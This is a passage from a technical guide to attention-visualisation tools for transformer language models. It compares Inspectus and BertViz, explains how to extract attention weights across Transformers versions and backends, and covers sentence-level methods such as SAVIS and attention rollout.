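Inspectus is therefore not tied to particular models. Weights from any program will do once the user has put them into one of these layouts. They need not even come from a softmax: labmlai's second tutorial uses nine random numbers. (As printed, that example stops with an error, because it stores the numbers as `attn` and then passes `arr`.)

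Inspectus's four-dimensional layout is easy to confuse with that of the Transformers library, where each layer's array also has four dimensions but the first is the text within the batch. If the user passes one of these arrays unchanged, Inspectus treats the texts as layers. A single text is displayed correctly except for the layer's number, but eight texts of equal length look like a model with eight layers. The size check does not catch this because it covers only the last two dimensions.

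The second argument is the list of tokens. labmlai's documentation marks it as optional, but the function raises an error without it. A third argument holds the key tokens if they differ from the query tokens, so Inspectus can also show cross-attention, for example between a German translation and its English source. Encoder, decoder and cross-attention each need a separate call, whereas BertViz combines them in one view with a menu.

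Passing in a whole model at once is convenient, but the result is harder to interpret. The attention matrix has one cell for each pair of tokens, so it combines the weights of all heads. A previous-token head and a first-token sink would then look like one head that does both. labmlai's description also suggests that the heat map of layers and heads has one total for each layer and one for each head number. If so, the total for head 5 adds up the weights of the fifth head in every layer, although these heads share only a number.

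The layer totals can also mislead, because the layer with the highest total may not contain the strongest head. A layer whose twelve heads each give 0.1 to the selected word totals 1.2, while a layer with one head that gives 0.9 and eleven that give nothing totals only 0.9. Passing in one layer at a time avoids both problems, because each head total then belongs to one head.

The user can also choose which charts to open, their colours, and a light or dark theme. The developer, labmlai, lists two more charts that don't open by default, `token_dim_heatmap` and `line_grid`, in its documentation without explaining them. Their names suggest that the first is a heat map of tokens against layers or heads and the second is a line drawing.

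### The same head in Inspectus and BertViz

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small makes a good test case, since Vig and Belinkov's measurements show that it attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. The sentence is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which GPT-2 splits into nine tokens, one per word. The preparation is the same for both tools, and only the calls differ:

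```python
inspectus.attention(attentions[4][0, 11], tokens)

head_view(attentions, tokens, layer=4, heads=[11])
```

To use Inspectus, the user extracts the chosen head's attention weights from the model's output and passes them in as a two-dimensional array. BertViz takes the whole output and shows the chosen head first. The following comparison assumes an ideal previous-token head, which puts all its attention on the preceding token. The real head comes close to this ideal.

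| Task | Inspectus | BertViz's head view |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the whole pattern | A stripe of dark cells directly below the diagonal | Parallel lines, each rising by one word |
| See what "fox" attends to | Click "fox" among the query tokens; in the key-token heat map, only "brown" is dark | Select "fox" on the left; one line to "brown" remains |
| See what attends to "brown" | Click "brown" among the key tokens; in the query-token heat map, only "fox" is dark | Select "brown" on the right; one line from "fox" remains |
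| See how much attention each word gets in total | Read the key-token heat map | Judge by eye how many lines end at each word |
| Move to another head | Run the code again with other numbers | Click on the coloured squares or use the layer menu |

For this head, the two tools show the same thing equally well. The lines are easier to follow at first, because the words are next to each other and the reader does not have to match rows with columns. The key totals add little. "The" has the highest total, 2, only because it has to attend to itself. The next seven words have 1 each, and "dog" has 0 because no word follows it.

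The tools differ more when the user knows which words to examine but not which head. To find the heads in layer 4 that connect "fox" with "brown", the user passes `attentions[4][0]` to Inspectus, selects "fox" as the query token and "brown" as the key token, and compares the twelve head totals. In BertViz, the user can turn on all twelve heads and select "fox", but must compare the coloured marks on "brown" by eye. BertViz's model view shows more heads at once, but without the words. Neither tool searches all 144 heads and returns a list. A few lines of Python can do this by taking the weight from "fox" to "brown" in every head and sorting the results.

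BertViz is more convenient for browsing and can do several things that Inspectus can't. Its neuron view traces a weight back to the entries of the query and key vectors. Inspectus can't do this for any model, because it takes only finished weights as input. An Inspectus user can see that "fox" attends to "brown" but can't tell whether the word's position or its meaning is responsible.

BertViz can also show only the lines between two sentences and save a view as an HTML file. In Inspectus, the user would have to shift-click each token in a sentence to select it, and the attention function has no option for saving. Neither tool shows the value vectors or measures how a head affects the output.

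### Token metrics, distributions and upkeep

labmlai has extended Inspectus beyond attention. PyPI's *Inspectus* page for version 0.1.0 describes a tool for large language models with only the attention displays. The current GitHub page calls it a tool for machine learning in general and documents two more functions.

`inspectus.tokens` colours each token of a text by a number the user has calculated, such as the loss (how badly the model predicted the token) or the entropy (how uncertain the prediction was). The user can switch between several of these measures in a menu. This could help the user choose which tokens to examine in the attention displays, such as those the model predicted badly, but the user has to select them again there by hand.

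`inspectus.distribution` is a tool for monitoring training and does not involve attention. It shows how a set of numbers changes over time, as up to five coloured bands around the median. The edges of the bands are fixed percentiles, and for normally distributed data all but the two outermost edges are spaced half a standard deviation apart. labmlai's example uses the plot to find outliers in the loss of a model that learns to recognise handwritten digits.

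The latest release appears to be version 0.2.0. piwheels' *inspectus* (2024) dates the first release to 20 May 2024 and version 0.2.0 to 19 October, with 17 releases in those five months. The download statistics on pepy.tech's *inspectus* page also include no newer version. Version 0.2.0 has the most downloads there, with 256 in the last quarter, and a newer release would normally have overtaken it. Development seems to have stopped around the same time. SourcePulse's undated *inspectus by labmlai* page describes the project as a year old, with its last change nine months earlier and no new problem reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days.

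People also use Inspectus much less than BertViz. pepy.tech counts 455 Inspectus downloads in 30 days, while DepScope's weekly figure for BertViz works out to about 13,000 over the same length of time, although the two sites may count differently. The 455 probably overstates the number of users, because each of the old versions that pepy.tech lists, including the first, had between 60 and 90 downloads in the quarter. That looks more like automatic copying of the whole package index than people choosing outdated releases.

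The lack of updates matters less for the attention displays than it would for a tool that must run the model. Inspectus needs only an array of attention weights and a list of tokens, so a release from 2024 can still draw the attention of a model from 2026, as long as the user can extract the weights.

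## Getting attention weights out of a current model

BertViz and Inspectus can draw the attention of almost any transformer once the user has its attention weights, but many current models don't return them by default. The model still predicts the next token as usual, but the part of its output reserved for the weights is empty because the software either calculates attention without producing a weight matrix or produces one and discards it.

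### Where the weight matrix disappears

The Transformers library offers several implementations of attention, which it calls backends. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, they all perform the same computation and differ only in how they carry it out. Eager attention calculates the whole matrix of scores, turns it into attention weights, and then uses those weights to add up the value vectors. Because the full matrix of weights is in memory, the program can return it along with the result.

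On a graphics processor (GPU), this is slow for long texts. The matrices don't fit into the small, fast memory on the chip, so the GPU has to write them to its larger, slower memory and read them back. FlashAttention avoids this by working through the matrix in small blocks. Ohayon, Lamprecht and colleagues (2025), in *Block Sparse Flash Attention*, describe how its second version handles each block of queries:

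1. Load a block of keys and compute its scores in the fast memory.
2. For each query, subtract the largest score so far and take the exponentials.
3. Load the matching values, multiply them by the exponentials and add the products to a running result. Add the exponentials themselves to a running total.
4. If the block contains a new largest score, first shrink the earlier result and total to match.
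5. Move on to the next block of keys. After the last one, divide the result by the total.

In "cats chase mice", the query of "mice" had scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. If each value vector is a single number (10, 20 and 30) and each block contains one key, the calculation goes as follows:

| Key | Score minus largest score | Exponential | Running total | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
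| chase | −1 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 17.36 |
| mice | −2 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 21.42 |

Dividing 21.42 by 1.50 gives about 14.25, the same result as eager attention. The weight of "cats" would be 1.00 divided by 1.50, or 0.67, but the program never does this division. The total is complete only after the last block, and by then the program has discarded the separate exponentials.

For use in training, FlashAttention keeps one number per query, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, which is 2.408 here. This number and the score for "cats" are enough to recover the weight, $\exp(2 - 2.408)$, or about 0.67. A program can therefore easily recalculate the weights from the queries and keys, even though FlashAttention never stored them.

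Scaled dot-product attention (SDPA) is a PyTorch function and the default backend in Transformers. It selects the fastest method available for the hardware, often a fused one that avoids building the whole matrix of attention weights. Sometimes SDPA builds the matrix anyway. Butterfingrz and Vlasjuk fixed one such case in *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA when key/value head_dim > 256*, where SDPA silently built the matrix for some layers of Gemma 4 and ran out of memory on long texts. Even when SDPA builds the matrix, a visualisation tool can't get it, because SDPA discards it and returns only the result of attention.

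### What each version of Transformers returns

The reliable method is to choose eager attention explicitly when loading the model:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2", attn_implementation="eager")
outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
assert outputs.attentions and all(a is not None for a in outputs.attentions)
```

The last line stops the program if any layer returned no attention weights. Checking the length of the output is not enough, because a model with 12 layers can return a tuple of 12 `None` values. If the model is already loaded, calling `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` has the same effect as the loading option.

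Without this setting, the result depends on the version of the library. For GPT-2, it looks like this:

| Version | Default backend | Result of `output_attentions=True` |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4.41 | Eager | Attention weights |
| 4.42 to at least 4.48 | SDPA | A warning, then a switch to eager attention, which returns the weights |
| 5 | SDPA | Probably `None` for each layer |

A user in the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* found that GPT-2's output had changed between versions 4.41 and 4.42, apparently because SDPA had become the default, and got the old output back by choosing eager attention. Other models switched to SDPA at other times. Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa* made it the default for BERT with PyTorch 2.1.1 or later. In January 2025, the library still logged a warning when it switched back to eager attention. The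 contributor gante (2025) proposed dropping this warning when PyTorch compiles a model, because the warning was stopping many models from generating text with attention weights.

Version 5 instead attaches small functions called hooks to parts of the model and collects whatever those parts return, as Hugging Face's documentation page *model output tracing* explains. Attention functions don't have to return weights, and SDPA has none to return, so the likely result is a row of `None` values, perhaps with a warning. Requesting the weights through the model's configuration, as BertViz's instructions do, may instead cause an error or select eager attention. Setting the backend explicitly avoids this uncertainty.

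Eager attention should remain available. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that the eager code would stay in each model's own file, while the other backends would move to a shared interface. Version 5 also dropped TensorFlow support, so users may need version 4 to convert older TensorFlow models. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0, released on 29 October 2026, as the latest, and its notes mention no change to how the library returns attention weights.

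An empty result can also come from a bug in the library. In an early release of version 5, CLIP, a model that connects images with text, calculated its attention weights but didn't return them. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* describes the fix, and the release notes, *New Model additions*, list it under version 5.1.0. Upgrading the library solves this kind of problem, but changing the backend doesn't.

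Models that come with their own code may behave differently. In *Extracting attention maps*, roeehendel reported that the code for Falcon, an open language model, did not support `output_attentions=True` because it called SDPA directly. Whisper, a speech-to-text model, needs attention weights to determine when each word was spoken. In the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user who wanted faster transcription found that only the eager version could provide these times. *modeling audio*, which contains code based on Whisper's, avoids this limit by calculating the weights separately whenever the user requests them.

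### Checking that the weights are right

A model can return a full set of attention weights that are still wrong. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected a masking error in Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other models. SDPA can apply the causal mask itself, so the library had probably left out the explicit mask needed after the switch to eager attention. A decoder-only model with this error would show nonzero weights above the diagonal, where they should all be zero.

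Users who supply their own four-dimensional mask can cause the same problem when they switch to eager attention. SDPA accepts a mask of true and false values, but eager attention requires numbers, which it adds to the scores. Zero leaves a token visible, and minus infinity hides it. If the user writes 1 for "visible" and 0 for "hidden", as in an ordinary padding mask, no tokens are hidden, and those marked 1 have the exponentials of their scores multiplied by about 2.7.

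Switching backends can also change the model's output slightly. In *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, one user reports different scores for the next token whenever they request attention weights, and suspects that the switch to eager attention is the cause. The differences usually come from rounding, but a small one can change the chosen token if two candidates have nearly equal scores. Anyone explaining a particular answer should therefore check that the model still gives it under eager attention.

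Printing the model is no longer a good way to tell which backend it uses. In *Issue with LlamaSdpaAttention Not Being Utilized*, a user of version 4.48.3 saw the class name `LlamaAttention` and concluded that SDPA was off. The same class now serves every backend because the library moved them into a shared interface.

### How much memory the weights need

The memory for a full set of attention weights is

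$$M = L \times H \times N^2 \times b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $N$ is the number of tokens and $b$ is the number of bytes per weight. A 32-bit number takes up 4 bytes and a 16-bit number takes up 2. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers of 32 heads, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 2*, and Llama-3-8B has the same dimensions.

| Model | Tokens | Bytes per weight | Memory |
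|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 heads) | 1,024 | 4 | 0.6 GB |
| 32 layers, 32 heads | 1,024 | 2 | 2.1 GB |
| 32 layers, 32 heads | 4,096 | 2 | 34 GB |
| 32 layers, 32 heads | 8,192 | 2 | 137 GB |

At 8,192 tokens, the attention weights no longer fit on the 80 GB GPUs that Ohayon and colleagues used, although an 8-billion-parameter model takes up only 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

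Returning attention weights adds very little processing time for short texts. *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* (2026) describes a faster way of collecting outputs, which developers of the library tested in February 2026. In their test, Llama 3 8B took 33.3 milliseconds to process two texts of 56 tokens each, and 34.1 milliseconds when it also returned its attention weights.

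Setting `output_attentions=True` can make a model run out of memory even if it otherwise runs well under eager attention. Eager attention normally holds the matrices of only one layer at a time and then reuses the space, but requesting the weights keeps every layer's matrices in memory until the forward pass ends. In the last row of the table, one layer takes 4.3 GB and a single head 0.13 GB. Peak memory use is higher than the formula's result because the program also needs space for the scores while it calculates the weights.

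### Extracting only some of the weights

The simplest way to save memory is to keep one layer. Under eager attention, each attention module in a recent Llama model returns its result and its weights as a pair, and a hook can pick up the weights:

```python
saved = {}

def keep(module, args, output):
    saved["weights"] = output[1].cpu()

handle = model.model.layers[20].self_attn.register_forward_hook(keep)
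model(**inputs)
handle.remove()
```

This code saves the weights of layer 20, counting from zero, and moves them from the GPU to the computer's main memory. Because the code doesn't set `output_attentions=True`, the library discards the other layers' weights as it runs, which reduces the stored weights from 137 GB to 4.3 GB. TransformerLens, a library for studying the inside of language models, can also store selected activations this way.

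Often the user wants to know only where one token attends, for example the last token before an answer. This takes up one row per head. With 1,024 heads and 8,192 tokens, all the rows together need 17 MB in 16-bit numbers. The model can read everything before the token with SDPA and then process the token itself with eager attention:

```python
model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa")
past = model(input_ids[:, :-1], use_cache=True).past_key_values

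model.set_attn_implementation("eager")
row = model(input_ids[:, -1:], past_key_values=past,
            output_attentions=True).attentions
```

The first call stores the keys and values of the earlier tokens in a cache. The second call compares one new query with all the stored keys. In a decoder-only model, this method also works for a token in the middle of a text if the user cuts the text off after it, because later tokens can't affect its row of attention weights. Inspectus can draw the result because it accepts separate lists of attending and attended tokens.

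Another option is to recalculate rows from the queries and keys. This needs more care, because the user must capture the vectors after the model has added position information, then apply the same scaling and mask as the model. Comparing the results with the eager weights on a short text would expose most mistakes.

Researchers who need only the column totals, which Inspectus displays for each key token, can avoid the matrix. Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning how to Forget*, report that none of the fast attention programs derived from FlashAttention return these totals, so they wrote code that does. They use the totals to decide which tokens to remove from the cache, after dividing each total by the time the token has been there to offset the advantage of early tokens. The totals show how much attention each token receives, but not which tokens it comes from.

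Advanced users can also register their own attention function that returns weights for chosen heads. Hugging Face warns that they must also register a matching mask function. Otherwise the library passes no mask to the new function, and the causal mask can disappear without an error.

### Shared keys and sliding windows

Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. Each head still has its own queries and so its own attention pattern, and BertViz and Inspectus can draw all of them. Hugging Face's *GptOss* documentation lists defaults of 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer for the library's version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so eight heads share each set of keys and values.

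A standard picture doesn't show this grouping. Heads 0 to 7 compare their queries with identical keys, so similar patterns among them may partly reflect the shared keys. If two heads in a group also have the same pattern, they get the same information from the values and differ only in how that information is processed afterwards. Recalculating weights by hand requires matching each head with the right set of keys.

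In a layer with a sliding window, a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The default window in the gpt-oss configuration is 128 tokens. In Flint, a model from the company Recursive that was added to the library in version 5.21, most layers have a window covering the current token and the previous 512, and the rest use full attention. Under eager attention, the library still returns a square matrix for a windowed layer, but everything outside a band along the diagonal is zero. With a window of 128, more than 98% of the cells in a row of 8,192 are zero.

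As with Longformer, distant tokens can still matter where these weights are zero, because information from them can arrive indirectly. A token can take in information from 127 positions back in one layer, and that information may have come from another 127 positions back in the layer before.

Windows also distort comparisons between layers. Once a text is longer than the window, later tokens can't attend to the first token, so a windowed head can't have a first-token sink in the rows for those tokens. A tool that ranks heads by their share of attention to the first token would put all windowed heads near the bottom. The `layer_types` configuration setting shows which layers have windows, and users should compare windowed heads with one another. If the cache keeps only the tokens inside the window, the one-token method above also returns a shorter row for these layers, and the first column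 of that row is no longer the first token of the text.

### Learned sinks

In gpt-oss, each head has a learned sink, an extra score that competes with the scores of the real tokens but has no token in the text. With $s_{i,j}$ for the scaled score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $c$ for the head's sink score, the attention weight becomes

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(c) + \sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(s_{i,m})}$$

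A sink score of 2 would change the weights of "mice" from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The sink gets the remaining 0.40. The array the library returns has a row and a column for each token but no column for the sink, so the row for "mice" sums to 0.60.

BertViz would draw fainter lines and no line for the sink's share. In Inspectus, the totals for the query tokens would vary even with all tokens selected, reflecting how much attention each gives to the sink. The sink's share is 1 minus the sum of the row, and the user can add it as an extra labelled column. Rescaling the rows to sum to 1 would be a mistake, because a head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink would then look as active as one that ignores it.

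Hugging Face's documentation says gpt-oss can't use SDPA because the sink needs access to the scores before the softmax. For speed, it recommends FlashAttention or the more adaptable Flex Attention. Eager attention is still the right choice for getting a matrix to draw. Flint also has learned sinks, so its weights need the same correction.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces computation by skipping some pairs of tokens. Ohayon and colleagues compute the scores for every block, then leave out the values of any block whose highest score falls below a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, this sped up processing of real documents by up to 1.13 times, with a 1.1% loss in accuracy.

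Switching to eager attention to draw a picture would undo the skipping. In the small example, if the fast program skips "mice", the other two weights rise from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27, because the softmax covers only two tokens. The eager picture shows all three tokens with the dense model's attention weights, so it misrepresents the model that produced the fast answer.

Other methods delete tokens from the cache. In the system that Seeger and colleagues describe, the cache has a fixed number of slots, and new tokens overwrite old ones once it is full. The overwritten tokens can differ between heads, so a token may still be in the cache for one head but not for another. The columns of the attention matrix are cache slots, and after some replacements they no longer follow the order of the text. A tool that labels the columns with the first tokens of the text would attach the wrong words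 to the weights. To label them correctly, the user needs the system's list of which token is in which slot.

Some models have sparse attention built in. DeepSeek's version uses a separate component, the indexer, to select which tokens the attention heads may use. A plot of the weights shows how a head divides its attention among the selected tokens, but a blank cell could mean that the indexer never selected the token. Explaining that choice requires the indexer's scores, which the usual attention output does not include.

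### Layers without attention weights

Hybrid models replace some attention layers with linear attention or state-space layers such as Mamba. These layers compress the text into a fixed-size state, update it with each new token, and calculate their output from it instead of comparing the token with every earlier one. The state has no separate entry for each token, so these layers have no attention weights for BertViz and Inspectus to display.

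If the library collects weights only from the true attention layers, the resulting tuple has fewer entries than the model has layers, and a visualisation tool can mislabel them. In a model where every fourth layer has attention, `attentions[0]` would come from the fourth layer and `attentions[1]` from the eighth, but a standard tool would label them 0 and 1. The visualisation would also omit the other three quarters of the layers, which move information between tokens too.

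Researchers can derive a matrix from some of these layers by calculating how strongly each earlier token influences each later one through the state. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) describes a tool that does this for image models but not for language models. It divides each image into patches, and clicking on one colours the others from light yellow to dark red by strength of connection. Derived weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they shouldn't share a colour scale with ordinary attention weights.

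### Closed models

Attention visualisation tools cannot show the attention weights of closed models, which people can reach only through a company's interface. The interface returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but no attention weights. Running the same text through an open model shows the open model's attention, and that model may have different layers, heads and tokens. If a product displays "attention" for a closed model, it must have estimated something else, such as how much the answer changes when it removes a word.

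Open models running on a server often don't return attention weights either. For example, version 5 of Transformers includes a server with an interface like OpenAI's that returns generated text. To see the attention weights, the user has to load the model in Python.

### Tools that run in the browser

With a notebook tool such as BertViz or Inspectus, the user can choose a backend, extract one layer and draw it straight away. Browser tools require less preparation, but they either need an exported file or come with their own model.

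With AttViz, which Blaž Škrlj and colleagues introduced in 2020, the user runs a model, exports the tokens and their attention values to a file, and opens it on the AttViz website. The tool colours the text and lets the user compare or combine heads. Because AttViz reads exported values, it doesn't depend on a particular version of Transformers, but it can't recover weights missing from the file.

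AttViz works with values for individual tokens. A full attention pattern has a value for each pair of tokens, so the user must reduce it first, for instance by taking one token's row or the column totals. Exporting full matrices as text would also produce very large files. GPT-2 small produces 151 million attention weights for 1,024 tokens, and writing each to six decimal places would take about 1.4 GB.

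Transformer Explainer, which researchers at Georgia Tech released in 2024, runs GPT-2 small in the user's browser, so it requires no export or installation. The user types a text, and the page shows how the model processes it, from the queries, keys and values to the masked attention matrix and the next-token probabilities. It's a good way to learn how the calculation works, but it can't load other models, so a user who wants to examine Llama or their own fine-tuned model needs a notebook tool.

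### AttentionMaskVisualizer

Hugging Face's Transformers library has its own small visualisation tool, `AttentionMaskVisualizer`, in `transformers.utils.attention_visualizer`. It shows which tokens each token is allowed to attend to, but doesn't display attention weights. In its Llama 2 documentation, Hugging Face creates a visualiser with the model's name and then passes it a sentence.

The causal mask makes the result for Llama 2 a triangle, which is the same for any text with the same number of tokens. A permitted pair may have a weight of 0.9 in one head and almost 0 in another, but the tool shows both the same way.

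The mask picture helps explain blank cells in a heat map. If the mask forbids that pair of tokens, the head could not give it any weight. If the mask permits the pair, either the weight is too small to see or something else has excluded the token, such as a sparse method or a cache that has deleted it. The picture can also show users that they built the mask incorrectly before they spend time interpreting the weights.

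## Attention in long texts

Attention weights for a long text are hard to read token by token. Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, drew a heat map of Wikipedia's article on computational linguistics, which has 2,233 tokens. One head's attention pattern for the article has almost 5 million cells, more than twice the number of pixels on a full HD screen. If a head spreads its attention evenly, each cell in the last row has a weight of about 0.0004, which is too small to see on a linear colour scale that also shows a weight of 0.9. A model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3-8B, has more than 5 billion weights for the article.

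Tools for long texts condense these weights by averaging them across heads and layers, grouping tokens into sentences, or tracing attention back through the layers to the input.

### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest way to summarise attention is to average the weights of all layers and heads into one matrix, as mattneary's *attention*, a small web app, does. The user selects a passage, and the app highlights the text that the passage attends to.

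Rows that each sum to 1 still sum to 1 after averaging, so the result looks like an ordinary attention pattern even if no head in the model has it. For example, an encoder might read a text of two tokens, with one head ($A$) in which each token attends mostly to itself and another ($B$) in which each attends mostly to the other token:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{A+B}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

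The average looks like a head that spreads its attention evenly, although both heads have strongly uneven attention. Averaging two heads with even attention would give the same picture.

Averaging also hides rare patterns behind common ones. If one head out of 1,024 gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, the average is about 0.0009. Attention sinks remain visible because so many heads have them. In GPT-2 small, they produce high weights in the first column of the averaged matrix for almost any text.

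Averaging over layers also ignores their order. Suppose "chase" attends to "cats" in layer 1 and "mice" attends to "chase" in layer 2. Information about "cats" can then reach "mice" through "chase". If the two layers swap places, it can't, because "mice" attends to "chase" before "chase" has attended to "cats". The average is the same in both cases.

### From tokens to sentences

SAVIS, the tool that Seo and colleagues built, draws attention between sentences. They chose the maximum over the mean to preserve strong signals from individual heads, since different heads often specialise in different patterns. Their score, inter-sentence attention (ISA), takes three steps:

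$$A(i,j) = \max_{l \in L} \alpha_l(i,j)$$

$$\beta_h(S_a, S_b) = \max_{(i,j) \in S_a \times S_b} A(i,j)$$

$$\mathrm{ISA}(S_a, S_b) = \max_{h \in H} \beta_h(S_a, S_b)$$

Here $\alpha_l(i,j)$ is the attention between tokens $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the two sentences, and $L$ and $H$ are the sets of layers and heads. The paper's definition of $\alpha_l$ also multiplies the softmax by the value vector. That would give a vector, which has no maximum in the ordinary sense, so the definition is probably a mistake and $\alpha_l$ is probably the usual attention weight. The first formula also omits the head index, which the later steps need.

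The order of the maxima makes no difference, so the three steps together find the largest weight between a token in one sentence and a token in the other, across all heads and layers. This leaves 2,500 scores for the Wikipedia article, which SAVIS splits into 50 sentences. The scores are easier to read, but the reduction does not save memory, because the model still has to return every token-level weight first.

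Seo and colleagues describe no correction for sentence length or attention sinks. Two sentences of 10 tokens have 100 token pairs per head, while two of 40 tokens have 1,600, so long sentences are more likely to contain a large weight. If even one head has a strong first-token sink, the opening sentence gets a score near 1 from every other sentence.

Neighbouring sentences have a similar advantage. A previous-token head attends from the first token of each sentence to the last token of the sentence before, so adjacent sentences should score close to 1 whatever their content. In one of the paper's examples, public relations practitioners asked the model Gemma 7B to reason about a comment and then rate it. SAVIS gave a score of 1.0 between the rating and the sentence just before it, where the model concluded its reasoning. Seo and colleagues took this as a sign that the conclusion had influenced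 the rating, but a previous-token head alone could have produced the same score.

Low scores are more informative. In another example, Gemma had given the wrong rating to a comment whose opening sentence strongly supported an environmental law. The score between that sentence and the rating was only 0.06, so no head in any layer gave the sentence a larger weight at that step. Information from the opening sentence could still have reached the rating through the sentences in between.

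### The mean as an alternative

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also study attention between sentences, but they average over all token pairs and keep the heads separate. The choice between mean and maximum can reverse a ranking, as it does for these two pairs of ten-token sentences:

| Pair | Weights | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong link | One weight of 0.9, the other 99 are zero | 0.9 | 0.009 |
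| Broad attention | All 100 weights are 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the second pair, every token of one sentence gives all its attention to the other sentence, but the pair's maximum attention weight is only a ninth of the first pair's. The maximum is better for finding a pronoun that refers to a name, and the mean is better for finding a sentence that the model uses as a whole.

Bogdan and colleagues examined 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. For each head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from later ones, counting only pairs at least four sentences apart to remove the effect of proximity. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few sentences. These sentences often contained a plan, an expression of doubt or a check of the work, and seldom a calculation.

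They then compared this attention with the effect of replacing a sentence. They had the model continue its solution 100 times from each point, with either the original sentence or a different one, and measured how much the later sentences changed. Sentences that got more attention from receiver heads tended to have a larger effect, but the rank correlation was only 0.22, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also acknowledge that a sentence's position in the text confounds the attention scores. A sentence-level picture of attention can therefore suggest which sentences to test by replacement, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

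### Using SAVIS

SAVIS is a Python library for Jupyter notebooks. The user enters a model name and a prompt, and the tool generates the text, collects the attention weights and draws a plot with one dot for each pair of sentences. A stronger colour means a higher score, and hovering over a dot displays both sentences with their exact score.

The user can then open a token-level heat map of a sentence pair, or one of the whole text for a particular layer and head. SAVIS can also pass just the sentence pair to BertViz's head view, which avoids BertViz's difficulties with long texts. These token-level views are important because users can't tell from the ISA score which head, layer or tokens it came from.

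According to its PyPI page, *SAVIS* 0.4.3 supports various models through the Transformers library. The model must return its attention weights, so the limits on fused attention and closed models apply here too. Seo and colleagues report results only for Gemma 7B and list the lack of tests on other architectures as a limitation.

### SAVIS compared with other tools

Unlike BertViz and Inspectus, SAVIS has a published user study. Seo and colleagues asked 20 participants to find and correct errors in Gemma's ratings of 100 public comments on environmental policy and 230 Amazon reviews. Participants had 60 minutes for each set. The ratings covered trust, satisfaction, commitment and control mutuality, four aspects of the relationship between an organisation and the public. When participants found an error, they could revise the prompt to prevent it.

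The study compared SAVIS, BertViz, the two together, Dodrio (a web tool for exploring transformers) and no visualisation. Each cell gives the average for the comments, then for the reviews:

| Tool | Errors found | Minutes to find an error | Prompt revisions | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 88.50 / 84.95 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 86.25 / 83.70 |
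| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 91.75 / 87.72 |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 87.75 / 84.46 |
| None | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 83.13 / 83.10 |

Before any revisions, Gemma's accuracy was 77.5% on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews. Using SAVIS and BertViz together gave the highest accuracy on all four aspects in both sets. SAVIS alone averaged higher than BertViz or Dodrio, though sometimes only slightly. On the reviews, it led Dodrio by about half a percentage point, or roughly one review in 230, and Dodrio did slightly better on commitment.

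The paper reports no significance tests and no measure of how much results varied between participants, so it is unclear whether differences this small are due to chance. It also doesn't describe how participants were divided among the tools. If each person used several tools on the same comments, they would have already known some of the errors when they opened the later tools. If each person used only one tool, an equal split would leave four people per condition.

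The gap between any visualisation and none is much larger, as people found at least three times as many errors with one. This doesn't establish that the attention weights were responsible, because a picture that points people to individual sentences may make them read more carefully, whatever numbers it displays. A control group shown the same dot plot with shuffled scores would have separated the two explanations.

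### Attention rollout

Averages and sentence scores don't account for how information mixes at each position from layer to layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace that mixture back to the input.

Rollout treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up all the paths that connect the same two tokens. It also has to account for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its existing vector and adds the result of attention to it. Abnar and Zuidema represent this with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

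$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R_1 = \hat{A}_1, \qquad R_l = \hat{A}_l\,R_{l-1}$$

$A_l$ is the attention pattern of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $R_l$ is the rollout up to that layer. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $R_l$ estimates how much of the information at position $i$ came from input token $j$. To study a single head, a user can combine that head's pattern with the averaged patterns of all the layers below.

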